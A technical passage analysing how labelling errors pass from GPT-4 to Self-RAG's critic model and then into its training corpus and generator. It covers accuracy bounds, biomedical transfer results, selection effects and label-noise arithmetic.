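Asai and colleagues do not report kappa or a confusion matrix for the critic, or the share of each label in the test set. FLAN-3B's scores give some indirect evidence about those shares. A trained model should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label, and FLAN-3B scored only 73.1% on IsSup, so the most common IsSup label probably made up no more than about 73% of the test set. If the critic used the labels in roughly the same proportions as GPT-4, its kappa would then be at least 0.83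 on IsSup and, by the same reasoning, at least 0.75 on Retrieve. Both values indicate good agreement beyond chance.

The IsRel result is more doubtful because the scores in the table don't rule out that GPT-4 called 80% of the passages relevant. If it did, a critic that always answered "relevant" would have done about as well as the real one. Here is what 80.2% agreement would mean under two assumptions about the labels, if the critic used each label as often as GPT-4 did.

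| Share of passages labelled relevant | Kappa | Share of GPT-4's "irrelevant" passages that the critic also rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.38 | 51% |

In the second case, the critic would accept about half of the passages that GPT-4 had rejected.

### Why is relevance harder to copy than support?

The critic scored 13 points lower on IsRel than on IsSup, even though it had far more seed labels for IsRel and only two values to choose from instead of three. Asai and colleagues don't explain this, so the following explanations are conjecture.

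IsSup may be easier to predict than IsRel because the critic can compare the wording of the passage with that of the sentence it should support. The prompt's rule that "fully supported" requires almost identical text may have made this comparison a better guide to the label. Short answers such as a name or a date would also help, because they either appear in the passage or don't. For IsRel, the critic sees the question and the passage but not the answer, so it must work out whether the passage would help.

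GPT-4 may know the answer and so recognise a helpful passage when a 7B model can't. In one worked example in the IsRel prompt, the question is what the Earth's rotation causes, and one of the options is "the cycling of AM and PM". The passage describes the cycle of day and night, and the labeller has to connect the two. In the other example, the question is how old someone must be to run for the US House of Representatives, and the passage gives the age for the Senate. That passage is on nearly the same subject as the question but is irrelevant. A retriever returns many passages like this because it selects them for their similarity to the query.

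Noise in GPT-4's labels could also have limited the critic's IsRel score. FLAN-3B and Llama 2-7B scored almost the same on IsRel, although Llama 2-7B scored far higher on IsSup. Both could have been close to the highest IsRel score that GPT-4's inconsistent labels allowed, in which case more seed labels or a larger critic would have helped little. Any such limit would be specific to this set of items and labels, not to relevance judgements in general, because the critic scored higher on IsRel when another team tested it on medical text.

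### The same critic on biomedical text

Asai and colleagues drew their test items from the same datasets as the critic's training items. Jeong and colleagues, who developed Self-BioRAG, tested the finished critic on biomedical instructions, using new GPT-4 labels as the reference. They also trained their own critics on part of their sample of about 5,000 instructions and kept the rest for testing.

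| Token type | Self-RAG critic, own test | Self-RAG critic, biomedical test | Self-BioRAG critic, 7B | Self-BioRAG critic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 93.8% | 65.8% | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| IsSup | 93.5% | 69.9% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| IsRel | 80.2% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| IsUse | 73.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

The critic's agreement with GPT-4 fell sharply on the two token types where it had been highest. Disagreement rose from about 6% to 34% on Retrieve and from 6.5% to 30% on IsSup. On the other two token types, the critic agreed with GPT-4 more often than before. A more uneven mix of labels could raise agreement by itself, for instance if the medical retriever found relevant passages nearly every time.

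The two tests differ in more than how familiar the subject matter is. Jeong and colleagues wrote new worked examples for GPT-4, which may have changed its labelling standards. For Retrieve, they print only the prompt that has GPT-4 read a passage and then choose between three options. Asai and colleagues also used a yes-or-no prompt based on the question alone, and its labels are probably easier to predict.

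If unfamiliarity had caused the whole drop, a critic trained on the biomedical items and their labels should have recovered most of it. The 7B critic trained this way recovered only about a quarter, 7 of 28 points on Retrieve and 6 of 24 on IsSup. Nearly doubling the critic's size added another one or two points. A few thousand examples may have been too few, or GPT-4's labels may have been less predictable on medical text. Jeong and colleagues write that the results for these two token types were far lower than they had expected.

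It is also unclear what the 7B critic started from. The section on its training names Llama 2, but the appendix describes it as "trained on Self-RAG", and the introduction mentions starting from weights that the Self-RAG team had released. If it started from Llama 2, a few thousand medical examples were enough to beat a critic trained on nearly 47,000 general ones. If it started from Self-RAG's weights, it had already learned from those general labels, including any errors it picked up from them, and its gains show only what the medical examples added.

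### Other fine-tuned judges outside their training data

Huang and colleagues tested four open judge models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on one another's test sets and on several new ones. One of them, JudgeLM-7B, was trained on GPT-4's labels to choose the better of two answers. It scored 82.4% on held-out labels from the same teacher, close to the 84.2% scored by a later version of GPT-4.

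The two models were much further apart on a set of adversarial tests, where the wrong answer is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. Random guessing would be right half the time. Depending on the test, GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of cases and JudgeLM in 23% to 47%. JudgeLM had apparently learned to rely on style much more than its teacher did. This barely lowered its score on the ordinary test, presumably because the better answer there is usually also better written. A critic could rely on style in the same way when predicting IsUse, and its agreement score would not reveal it.

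JudgeLM scored 68.2% on human-labelled comparisons built for another judge, PandaLM-7B, 14 points lower than on its own test. PandaLM itself scored only 69.0%, however, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the new items more than a failure to generalise. The largest losses came when the format changed, for example when Huang and colleagues asked a model that had learned to grade single answers to choose between two. Self-RAG's critic avoids this problem because it always works in the formats it trained on.

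A shortcut can cause more errors when new data break the pattern behind it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. A boundary in the original logs revealed the answer, and fine-tuned versions of two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, scored between 99.7% and 100%. The researchers then added text that disturbed this clue. The smaller model's score fell by at least 97 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36, although the same text had lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. If Self-RAG's critic relies mainly on shared wording to judge support, it could fail in a similar way on faithful paraphrases, or on sentences that reuse a passage's words but reverse its meaning. Asai and colleagues report no test like this.

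Small size is not the main obstacle. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the reference verdicts almost 90% of the time across eight benchmarks, without special training as a judge. Accuracy varied much more by subject in some model families than in others, with the gap between mathematics and general questions ranging from under 10% to nearly 40%.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well judges trained on older models' answers assess those of newer, stronger models. They used mathematics problems with known solutions, so their scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with a teacher. Judges trained by supervised fine-tuning, the method behind Self-RAG's critic, scored 1 to 4 points lower on the newer answers. But the same models had scored 3 to 5 points lower on them before any training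 as judges, so the newer answers were harder to assess to begin with.

A fairer measure is how much a judge gains from training on the newer answers instead. The gain was between 0.3 and 2 points with supervised fine-tuning, and between 4 and 8 points with methods that also train on examples of wrong verdicts, although those judges were usually more accurate overall. The critic's losses on biomedical text were much larger, at 24 and 28 points, which is another reason to doubt that unfamiliar content alone caused them.

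## How do teacher and critic errors combine?

Nobody has published a comparison between the Self-RAG critic's labels and human ones, but two known figures give bounds on the critic's accuracy: how often GPT-4 matched the authors' judgement, and how often the critic matched GPT-4.

If we treat the authors' judgement as correct, GPT-4, which matched it 90% of the time, would get 900 of 1,000 IsSup labels right and 100 wrong. The critic matched GPT-4 93.5% of the time, so it would differ from GPT-4 on 65 labels. In the worst case, GPT-4 was right on all 65, so the critic adds 65 mistakes to the 100 it copies, leaving 835 correct labels. In the best case, GPT-4 was wrong on all 65 and the critic corrects each one, leaving 965 correct labels.

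In general, if the teacher is right at rate a and the critic agrees with the teacher at rate b, the critic's accuracy c must satisfy

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

The lower limit is well known. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call it the trivial bound. Under this bound, a student's error can't exceed the teacher's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. The next table applies both limits to Self-RAG. Its last column recalculates the lower limit from the bottom of the 95% interval for GPT-4's accuracy.

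| Token type | Teacher right (a) | Critic agrees (b) | Critic's accuracy | Lower limit allowing for the 20-item sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% | 88.8–98.8% | about 70% |
| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% | 75.2–85.2% | about 57% |
| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% | 83.5–96.5% | about 63% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% | 53.5–93.5% | about 32% |

The ranges in the fourth column are rough because each teacher figure comes from only 20 items. Once that uncertainty is included, the upper limit rises to 100% for all four token types, since the interval for GPT-4's accuracy includes the critic's agreement rate, and the formula allows a critic that is always right when a equals b. The IsRel critic, for example, could be anywhere from 57% to 100% accurate. Having humans check more of GPT-4's labels would narrow these ranges, but even exact values of a and b would leave a range 10 points wide for IsRel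 and 40 for IsUse.

### Copied, corrected and new mistakes

The critic's position within the range depends on what it does when GPT-4 is wrong. Let s be the share of all items on which the critic copies a mistake, and u the share on which it corrects one. Then

$$c = b - s + u$$

The critic's score against GPT-4's labels overstates its accuracy if the critic copies more of GPT-4's mistakes than it corrects, and understates it if the reverse is true.

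A natural middle case is a critic that departs from GPT-4 equally often whether GPT-4 is right or wrong. IsRel has only two values, so every departure from a wrong label is a correction, and the accuracy is

$$c = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.95 \times 0.802 + 0.05 \times 0.198 \approx 0.77$$

This 77% is near the bottom of the range because GPT-4 makes few IsRel mistakes for the critic to correct. Nearly all of the critic's disagreements with GPT-4 therefore introduce errors. Although this critic's disagreements are unrelated to GPT-4's mistakes, it still copies 80% of those mistakes.

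Medical researchers, who often have to compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use "independent" in another sense. They call errors independent if the new test is no more likely to fail on cases where the old one failed than on other cases. If the critic's errors were independent of GPT-4's in this sense, its accuracy on IsRel would be about 84%, higher than its measured score, because GPT-4's mistakes would make some of the critic's correct labels look wrong. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors commonly make a measured score too low, and strongly correlated errors can make it too high. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three methods of correcting for errors in the reference, all of which require this independence. They suit a critic badly because it learned its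 task from the same labeller that serves as the reference.

Chang and colleagues trained an instruction-checking model on GPT-5's labels and compared teacher, student and human majority on the same 200 items, so shared and separate errors can be counted directly. GPT-5 matched the humans on 83.0% of the items. The student matched GPT-5 on 90.5% and the humans on 80.5%. Because there are only two possible labels, these three rates determine how many items both models labelled differently from the humans, and how many only GPT-5 or only the student did.

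| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 154 | 12 | 166 |
| GPT-5 wrong | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

The student repeated 27 of the 34 mistakes made by its teacher, GPT-5, corrected the other 7 and added 12 of its own. So 69% of its 39 mistakes were on items GPT-5 also got wrong. Given how often the student disagreed with GPT-5, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 73.5% to 92.5%, and would have been 76.7% if the disagreements were unrelated to GPT-5's mistakes. Its actual accuracy was slightly higher, at 80.5%, because it disagreed on 21% of the items GPT-5 got wrong and only 7% of those GPT-5 got right. With only seven corrections, the size of this advantage is uncertain.

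These results also rule out independence in the medical sense. A student that made no mistakes would have agreed with GPT-5 only 83% of the time. The actual student agreed 90.5% of the time, so the two must share some mistakes. In Self-RAG, the critic's 93.5% agreement with GPT-4 on IsSup also exceeds GPT-4's 90% accuracy, but that accuracy was measured on only 20 items, which is too few to support the same conclusion.

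### Shared mistakes without copying

A student and teacher can make the same mistake because the student learned it from the teacher, or because both find the item hard. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer when neither was deliberately trained on the other's labels. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42% against about 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong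 answer 87% of the time.

Support labels show a similar pattern. Thakur and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B label the pairs on which GPT-4o and a NIST judge disagreed. On the pairs that judges had labelled without help, kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for Llama and 0.29 for the person who re-judged the same pairs. The two models probably agreed more partly because they make some of the same mistakes. Self-RAG's critic comes from an earlier Llama model, so it may have shared some of GPT-4's mistakes even before it was trained on GPT-4's labels.

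Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers are used as the answer key for other models, as GPT-4's labels were for the critic. Models less accurate than the one that produced the key scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. More accurate models scored too low, because some of their right answers were marked wrong. If the critic is less accurate than GPT-4, its agreement with GPT-4's labels therefore probably overstates its accuracy.

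Training on a model's labels can still hold a student back. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained a small model to find and classify names in text, such as those of people, places or diseases. On four datasets, the small model scored within about three points of the large model whose labels it learned from. It scored 9 to 17 points higher when trained on clean labels, so the large model's labels evidently limited its score more than its own ability did.

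The overlap between the student's mistakes and the large model's varied by type of mistake. The large model had also made an error in about 79% of the places where the student missed a name, and in 81% of those where the student got a name's boundaries partly wrong. The overlap was 63% for names the student invented and 55% for names it put in the wrong category. A single rate of inherited error would hide these large differences. The same could be true of reflection tokens, where the critic might learn a teacher's habit, such as accepting any passage on the right subject, more reliably than an occasional misreading.

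### When a student corrects its teacher

Lang and colleagues studied the favourable case, in which a student's labels differ from its teacher's mainly where the teacher is wrong. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. Their student was a simple classifier that used numerical representations of each review's meaning.

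The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews that it covered. The student disagreed with the rule on up to 12% of these reviews, but it was wrong on at most 4%. By the general formula, its accuracy could have been as low as 77%, and it was at least 96%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%, so there the student did no better than its teacher. (The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.)

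Lang and colleagues attribute such corrections to correctly labelled items that resemble the mislabelled one. If there are many of them, a student that treats similar items alike can't reproduce the mistake without also getting them wrong. For example, a negative review that contains "incredible" resembles many negative reviews that the rule labelled correctly. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) likewise argues that some systematic departures from the teacher can be desirable.

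The critic probably has a chance to correct GPT-4's random mistakes this way, since most similar sentences will still have the right label, but it has no such chance with habitual mistakes. Lang and colleagues also focused mainly on teachers much weaker than their students, whereas Self-RAG's critic was much smaller than its teacher and had less knowledge to correct it with.

### The chain as a product of matrices

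Multiplying the teacher's confusion matrix by the critic's gives an estimate of the errors after two stages, including their direction. *Dual T* (2020), a paper on learning from mislabelled data, splits a matrix of label errors into two in this way, with an intermediate label between the correct label and the final one. In the labelling chain, the teacher's label is the intermediate one. If i is the correct label, l the teacher's and j the critic's, then

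$$P(j \mid i) = \sum_{l} P(l \mid i)\, P(j \mid l)$$

The equation assumes that the critic's error depends only on the teacher's label. If GPT-4 marks a sentence "fully supported", for example, the critic must be equally likely to change that label whether GPT-4 was right or wrong.

The TREC results for GPT-4o can serve as the teacher's matrix. Suppose the critic copies each label 93.5% of the time, as in Self-RAG's IsSup test, and gives each of the other two labels 3.25% of the time. These figures come from different models and data, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate Self-RAG's error.

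Take the pairs on which the human judge saw no support, which make up 34.7% of the total. GPT-4o labelled 13.7 of those 34.7 percentage points "no support", and the critic keeps 93.5% of them, or 12.8. It also turns 3.25% of the other 21.0 points into "no support", which adds 0.7. The result is 13.5. The same calculation for every cell gives this matrix, in per cent of all pairs:

| Human judge | Critic: full | Critic: partial | Critic: none | Total |
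|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 28.8 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 40.8 |
| Partial support | 9.6 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 24.5 |
| No support | 6.5 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 34.7 |
| Total | 44.9 | 35.6 | 19.5 | 100 |

The critic changes 6.5% of the labels, but agreement with the human judges falls only from 56% to about 54%. Its changes make 3.6% of all labels stop matching the judges' labels, but by chance they also bring another 1.4% into agreement.

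The critic is about as lenient as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's labels were higher than the judge's on 30.8% of pairs, and the critic's are higher on 30.9%. The critic's own errors show up as labels lower than the judge's, which rise from 13.2% to 15.4%. "No support" goes from 18% of labels to about 19.5%, still far below the judges' 35%. Evenly spread errors pull the share of every label towards one third, so even this small rise isn't a sign that the critic has noticed unsupported sentences.

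Under the same assumptions, the critic's accuracy depends on the teacher's in a simple way:

$$c = 0.0325 + 0.9025\,a$$

About nine tenths of any improvement in the teacher would therefore reach the critic's labels. If GPT-4o's accuracy were 78%, as the re-judging of disputed pairs suggested, the critic's would be about 74%, and if GPT-4o's were 90%, the critic's would be 84%. If the critic instead copied the 56% accurate teacher perfectly, its accuracy would rise by only 2 points. When one stage makes far more errors than the other, it largely determines the final accuracy, and improving the other stage helps little.

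The result depends more on which errors the critic makes than on how many. Suppose the critic still copies 93.5% of all labels, but every change turns "no support" into "partial support". "No support" then falls from 18% of labels to 11.5%, and the critic gives a higher label than the judge on about 36% of pairs. Agreement with the judges is about 52%, compared with 54% for the even-handed critic. Asai and colleagues' agreement score could not distinguish these two critics, but a confusion matrix for the critic would.

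The multiplication also assumes that the critic is equally likely to depart from the teacher's label whether that label is right or wrong, which is doubtful. Lang and colleagues point out that when a model does the labelling, its errors fall on particular items rather than at random. GPT-4 may give "fully supported" both to a sentence that repeats its passage word for word and to one that shares only a person's name with it, but a critic is probably more likely to label the second differently. Chang and colleagues' student showed this helpful pattern, departing from GPT-5 more often when GPT-5 was wrong.

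The general limits on the critic's accuracy hold without this assumption. If the teacher is 56% accurate and the critic copies 93.5% of its labels, the critic's accuracy must be between 49.5% and 62.5%. Even if every label the critic changed corrected an error, most of the teacher's errors would remain.

### Errors across the tokens of one example

The calculations so far cover a single label passing through two stages. A training example contains several labels, and the chance that all of them are right falls as their number grows. This differs from the compounding across stages, because adding labels doesn't make any individual label less accurate.

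A one-sentence answer with a retrieved passage has one token of each type. If the critic's disagreements with GPT-4 were independent of one another, all four tokens would match GPT-4's labels with probability

$$0.938 \times 0.802 \times 0.935 \times 0.735 \approx 0.52$$

For an answer of three sentences, each with its own passage and its own Retrieve, IsRel and IsSup tokens, the probability would be about 26%. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-4, so they don't account for GPT-4's own mistakes.

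Most of the labels are still the ones GPT-4 would have given, although the 52% figure may suggest that half are wrong. Asai and colleagues' agreement rates imply an average of 0.59 disagreements per four tokens, or about 15% of the labels. Correlation between the disagreements doesn't change this average, only how the disagreements are distributed among the examples.

Disagreements probably cluster, since a vague question or a badly written passage can make several judgements difficult at once. If all of them fell on the harder half of the examples, the critic's disagreement rate there would double for each token type, and all four tokens would match in only 22% of cases. In the easier half they would always match, so the overall share of fully matching examples would be 61% instead of 52%, with the same number of wrong labels. If the disagreements overlapped as much as possible, the share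 would be 73.5%, the agreement rate for IsUse alone. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would be 41%.

Asai and colleagues' test can't show which of these figures is closest to the true value, because they sampled the items for each token type separately. Testing the critic on complete examples, with GPT-4 labelling every token, would have measured the clustering directly.

A wrong Retrieve label can also remove other labels, because an example without a passage has no IsRel or IsSup token. A count of wrong labels would include the Retrieve error but not the two missing labels, which would have taught the generator to judge a passage.

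## Does annotating the corpus filter errors or concentrate them?

The critic's labels describe the training text and also help determine which passages enter it. When a sentence needs a passage, the retriever returns up to ten candidates, the critic labels all of them, and a rule based on those labels keeps one. The other candidates are discarded along with their labels, so the error rate among the labels that reach the generator can be lower or much higher than the critic's error rate over all its labels.

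### How the labels choose the text

Asai and colleagues set out the procedure in an appendix. For each input-output pair, it runs as follows.

1. The critic reads the input and the whole response and decides whether the response needs retrieval. If it doesn't, the critic adds a usefulness grade and the work on that pair ends.
2. If it does, the retriever searches with the input and the whole response as its query.
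3. A program splits the response into sentences. For each sentence the critic decides again whether a passage is necessary, this time with the preceding sentences and the passage from the first search in its input.
4. Where the critic decides on retrieval, it labels each candidate passage for relevance and support.
5. A passage qualifies if it has the label "relevant" and the sentence has the label "fully supported" or "partially supported". If several passages qualify, the one with the highest retrieval score goes into the corpus. If none does, the program picks one at random.
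6. At the end of the response, the critic adds the usefulness grade.

The paper's main text gives a shorter version, which omits the first decision and has the critic check support only for passages it found relevant. The usefulness grade does not affect the selection. One of the printed training examples, a conversation about German shepherds, stayed in the corpus with a usefulness grade of 2.

In the longer version, a sentence gets a passage only if the critic decides twice that retrieval is needed. This makes unnecessary retrieval less common but missed retrieval more common. Suppose the critic is wrong 6% of the time at each decision, in either direction, and its mistakes are independent. About 12% of the sentences that need a passage will then get none. In a response that needs no retrieval, fewer than 1 sentence in 200 will get a passage.

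A wrong "no" at the first decision removes the IsRel and IsSup labels from the whole response. The German shepherd conversation may contain a wrong "no" that affects only one sentence. Its first sentence, which describes the dogs as easily trained, obedient and intelligent, has no passage or support label. But the passage inserted for the next sentence describes the breed as easy to train, so it could have supported part of the first sentence too.

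### One supporting passage among ten

In an invented example of how selection affects the critic's mistakes, a sentence has ten candidate passages, and only one supports it. The critic accepts a passage by giving it both of the labels it needs to qualify. It accepts a supporting passage 90% of the time (its hit rate) and any other passage 5% of the time (its false-positive rate).

On average the critic misses the good passage 0.1 times per sentence and wrongly accepts 0.45 of the nine others. That makes 0.55 wrong labels in ten, or 5.5%. But it accepts only 1.35 passages per sentence, 0.9 rightly and 0.45 wrongly, so a third of its positive labels are false. In general, if a share π of the candidates are truly supporting, h is the hit rate and f the false-positive rate, the false share of the positive labels is

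$$\frac{(1-\pi) f}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

When three passages in ten are supporting instead of one, the share of accepted passages that are unsuitable falls from 33% to 11%. With five, it falls to 5%. The critic is equally good in all three cases, but it has fewer unsuitable passages to accept by mistake as the number of supporting passages rises.

Sentences that no passage supports are the worst case, because any passage that qualifies must be a mistake. The chance that the critic wrongly accepts at least one of k passages is

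$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

For ten passages, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% if the false-positive rate is 5%, and 89% if it is 20%. GPT-4o's rate was about 60% when measured against the TREC judges. However, a system had chosen to cite those passages, so they were probably harder to reject than an average search result.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. But a critic that wrongly accepts one passage about the wrong season of a television series will probably accept a similar one. False positives would then fall on fewer sentences than the formula predicts, with several on each.

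Another of the printed examples seems to include a false positive. The response describes a manager planning an event, and one sentence lists tasks such as creating a guest list, sending invitations and booking a venue. The passage inserted before it defines delegation as the assignment of responsibility to another person, and mentions none of these tasks. The critic labelled the sentence "partially supported", which was enough for the passage to qualify, but "no support" looks like the better label.

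### When the retrieval score helps

If the critic accepts several passages, the retrieval score determines which one is used. The result depends on how well that score separates the supporting passage from the ones the critic wrongly accepted. The table shows the results for 1,000 sentences like the one in the invented example, each with ten passages, only one of which supports it.

| Rank of the supporting passage among those accepted | Right positive label | False positive label | Right negative label | Missed supporting passage | Wrong labels in the corpus |
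|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 900 | 37 | 57 | 6 | 4.3% |
| Random | 722 | 215 | 57 | 6 | 22.1% |
| Always last | 567 | 370 | 57 | 6 | 37.6% |

Before selection, 5.5% of the labels were wrong. With a perfect ranking, selection would filter out some errors and lower this rate slightly. A ranking unrelated to support would raise it about fourfold. To keep the rate at 5.5%, the retriever would have to rank the supporting passage above every wrongly accepted one in about 96% of the cases where they compete.

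Asai and colleagues used an off-the-shelf retriever, Contriever-MS MARCO, which scores passages by how closely they match the query. Since the query contains the answer, this should often help. For the *Walking Dead* question, a passage that gives October 23, 2016 has more in common with the query than one that gives no date.

But the score can also reinforce the critic's mistakes. An article on the wrong season shares the title, the cast and much of the wording with the right one. If the critic relies partly on shared wording to judge support, it will tend to accept the same misleading passages that the retriever ranks highly. If a dataset's answer gives the wrong date, a search that includes that date will tend to bring up passages about other events on that date, and the critic may label one of them as partial support.

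The rule also treats full and partial support alike, so a partially supporting passage with a higher score displaces a fully supporting one. The generator then trains on weaker evidence than the search found, and the corpus contains more "partially supported" labels than necessary, although this doesn't make any label wrong.

### The negative examples that remain

Without the random choice at the end of step 5, the corpus would contain almost no passages labelled "irrelevant" and almost no sentences labelled "no support", so the generator would have little chance to learn either token. The event-planning example includes a negative that this fallback preserved. The critic marked a passage about the experts needed for a workshop "irrelevant", and the corpus kept it before a later sentence suggesting that a graphic designer might design the invitations.

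That sentence also shows where such negatives come from. It is a made-up illustration that probably no encyclopedia passage supports, so the critic's decision to retrieve was arguably the original mistake. The fallback applies only when the critic has rejected every candidate, which happens most often with sentences that no passage could support. An ordinary factual sentence with one good passage usually enters the corpus with a positive label, and the nine passages the critic correctly rejected are left out.

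In the invented example, 86.5% of the critic's labels are negative before selection, but only 6.3% of those in the corpus are. Only one in ten of the remaining negatives is wrong. In use, the generator must judge every passage the retriever returns, including the poor ones, because no critic has filtered them first. Its training data therefore contains a much higher share of favourable labels than it should give in use.

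### Searching with the answer

The search query probably widens this gap. At inference, the generator hasn't written the answer yet, so the retriever can't search with it. According to the paper, the query instead consists of the user's input and the preceding sentence of the output.

The contrast is sharper in the code that Asai and colleagues released. According to its instructions, the retrieval script takes its query from a field containing the question or instruction. The evaluation files come with passages already retrieved, and for short answers the system typically retrieves only once. A one-sentence answer has no preceding sentence, so the retriever uses only the question.

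Asai and colleagues write that their data creation "precisely mimics" the process at inference. The order of the steps and the placement of the tokens do match, but the queries differ, because the one used in training contains the answer. Such a query should find more supporting passages, which would make positive labels more common in training than in use and lead the generator to expect them. This effect is inferred, since Asai and colleagues don't report comparing the two kinds of search.

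Suppose 80% of the support labels in training are favourable, but only 40% of the sentences in use deserve a favourable label. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as a date that does not appear in the passage, is four times as common in unsupported sentences as in supported ones. A sentence with this sign would have a 50% chance of being supported in the training data, but only a 14% chance in use. A generator that had learned the training proportions perfectly would therefore greatly overrate such sentences.

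Clear cases would be affected much less, since a passage that repeats the answer word for word is strong evidence whatever the proportions. Searching with the answer also has an advantage. If it raises the proportion of supporting passages from one in ten to three in ten, the false share of the critic's positive labels falls from 33% to 11%, as in the earlier calculation. However, the corpus would then have a less realistic mixture of labels.

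Other differences between training and use could widen or narrow the gap. For biographies and open-domain questions, Asai and colleagues added five passages from a web search engine, which may have partly made up for what the query lacked. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers, they used five passages per question that came with the benchmark and that another retriever had found. The paper doesn't report how often each token occurs in the generator's training data, but the release includes the full training file, so anyone could count.

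### Self-BioRAG's filter

Jeong and colleagues added an explicit filter when they built the corpus for Self-BioRAG. They removed instructions for which their critic had produced a token outside the defined set, such as "continue generation". This cut the corpus by almost a third.

| Source of the instructions | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mol-Instructions | 51,493 | 38,156 | 26% |
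| MedInstruct | 52,002 | 36,429 | 30% |
| Jeong and colleagues' own set | 18,854 | 10,143 | 46% |
| Total | 122,349 | 84,728 | 31% |

The filtering probably removed some real errors. An undefined token can't match a valid GPT-4 label, so it would have counted as a disagreement in the critic's test. If such tokens made up many of the 7B critic's disagreements with GPT-4 on Retrieve, the remaining Retrieve labels would be noticeably better than the test score suggests.

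However, like the format filter on GPT-4's replies in Self-RAG, this filter can't catch a wrong label that is correctly formatted. It would remove such a label only if another label for the same instruction were malformed. Catching the mistake would require checking the label's content, or at least the critic's confidence in it.

The losses were also uneven. The team's own instructions, generated with a language model, fell from 15% of the corpus to 12%. The paper doesn't break the removals down by token, but "continue generation" looks like a garbled form of "continue", the valid Retrieve value for going on with a passage already in use. That value applies only partway through a longer answer, so the filter may have removed long answers more often than short ones. This would fit the drop in the team's own set, since text generation made up 42% of a sample of 100 from it, although the sources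 differ in other ways too.

Form may not have been the only criterion. A caption in the paper calls some token values "desirable during data construction" because they help to preserve the existing instructions, which could mean that unfavourable labels also led to removals. If so, not all such examples were removed, because one of the training examples that Jeong and colleagues print has a relevant passage about cystic fibrosis that the critic labelled as not supporting the answer.

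## Does the generator learn the errors or average them out?

The generator is trained on the critic's labels as ordinary text, with nothing to mark the wrong ones. Whether it learns to repeat a mistake depends mainly on whether it can predict the mistake from the rest of its input.

### Learning a frequency

Take a group of passages that look alike to the generator, and suppose the critic labelled a share q of them "relevant". If the generator gives "relevant" the probability g throughout this group, the average log-probability it gives to the critic's labels is

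$$q \log g + (1-q)\log(1-g)$$

The derivative is zero where q/g = (1 − q)/(1 − g), so the maximum lies at g = q. With q at 0.8, the average is −0.50 if the generator also uses 0.8, but −0.93 if it uses 0.99. Training therefore penalises a generator for giving a label a higher probability than the label's frequency in the data. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that minimising the usual training loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the generator's token probabilities should approach how often the critic uses each label on similar inputs.

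Now let p be the share of the group that really is relevant, and suppose the critic flips each label with probability e, whatever the passage contains. It then writes "relevant" on a share 1 − e of the relevant passages and a share e of the others, so

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If e is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so the most likely label is still the right one. But every probability moves towards one half, as the table shows.

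| Really relevant (p) | Learned probability, e = 5% | e = 20% | e = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 42% |

The finished system compares these probabilities with a threshold and adds them to its ranking scores, so a shift in them can affect its output even when the most likely label is right.

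The generator can average out random errors only if it sees enough similar examples. If five passages are all clearly relevant and the flip rate is 20%, there is about a 6% chance that most of their labels are wrong. With 25 passages, the chance is below 0.1%. At a flip rate of e, the generator needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to identify the more common label as reliably as it would with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Random errors therefore do the most harm on rare kinds of input.

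The formula changes if the critic makes one mistake more often than the other. Suppose it calls irrelevant passages relevant at rate e₊ and relevant ones irrelevant at rate e₋. Then

$$q = e_{+} + (1 - e_{+} - e_{-})\,p$$

With e₊ at 30% and e₋ at 5%, the generator learns a 53% probability of relevance for a group in which only 35% of the passages are relevant. The most likely label is then wrong, although both error rates are well below 50%. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested also tended to err towards "relevant", so IsRel may have this problem.

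### When the errors follow a pattern

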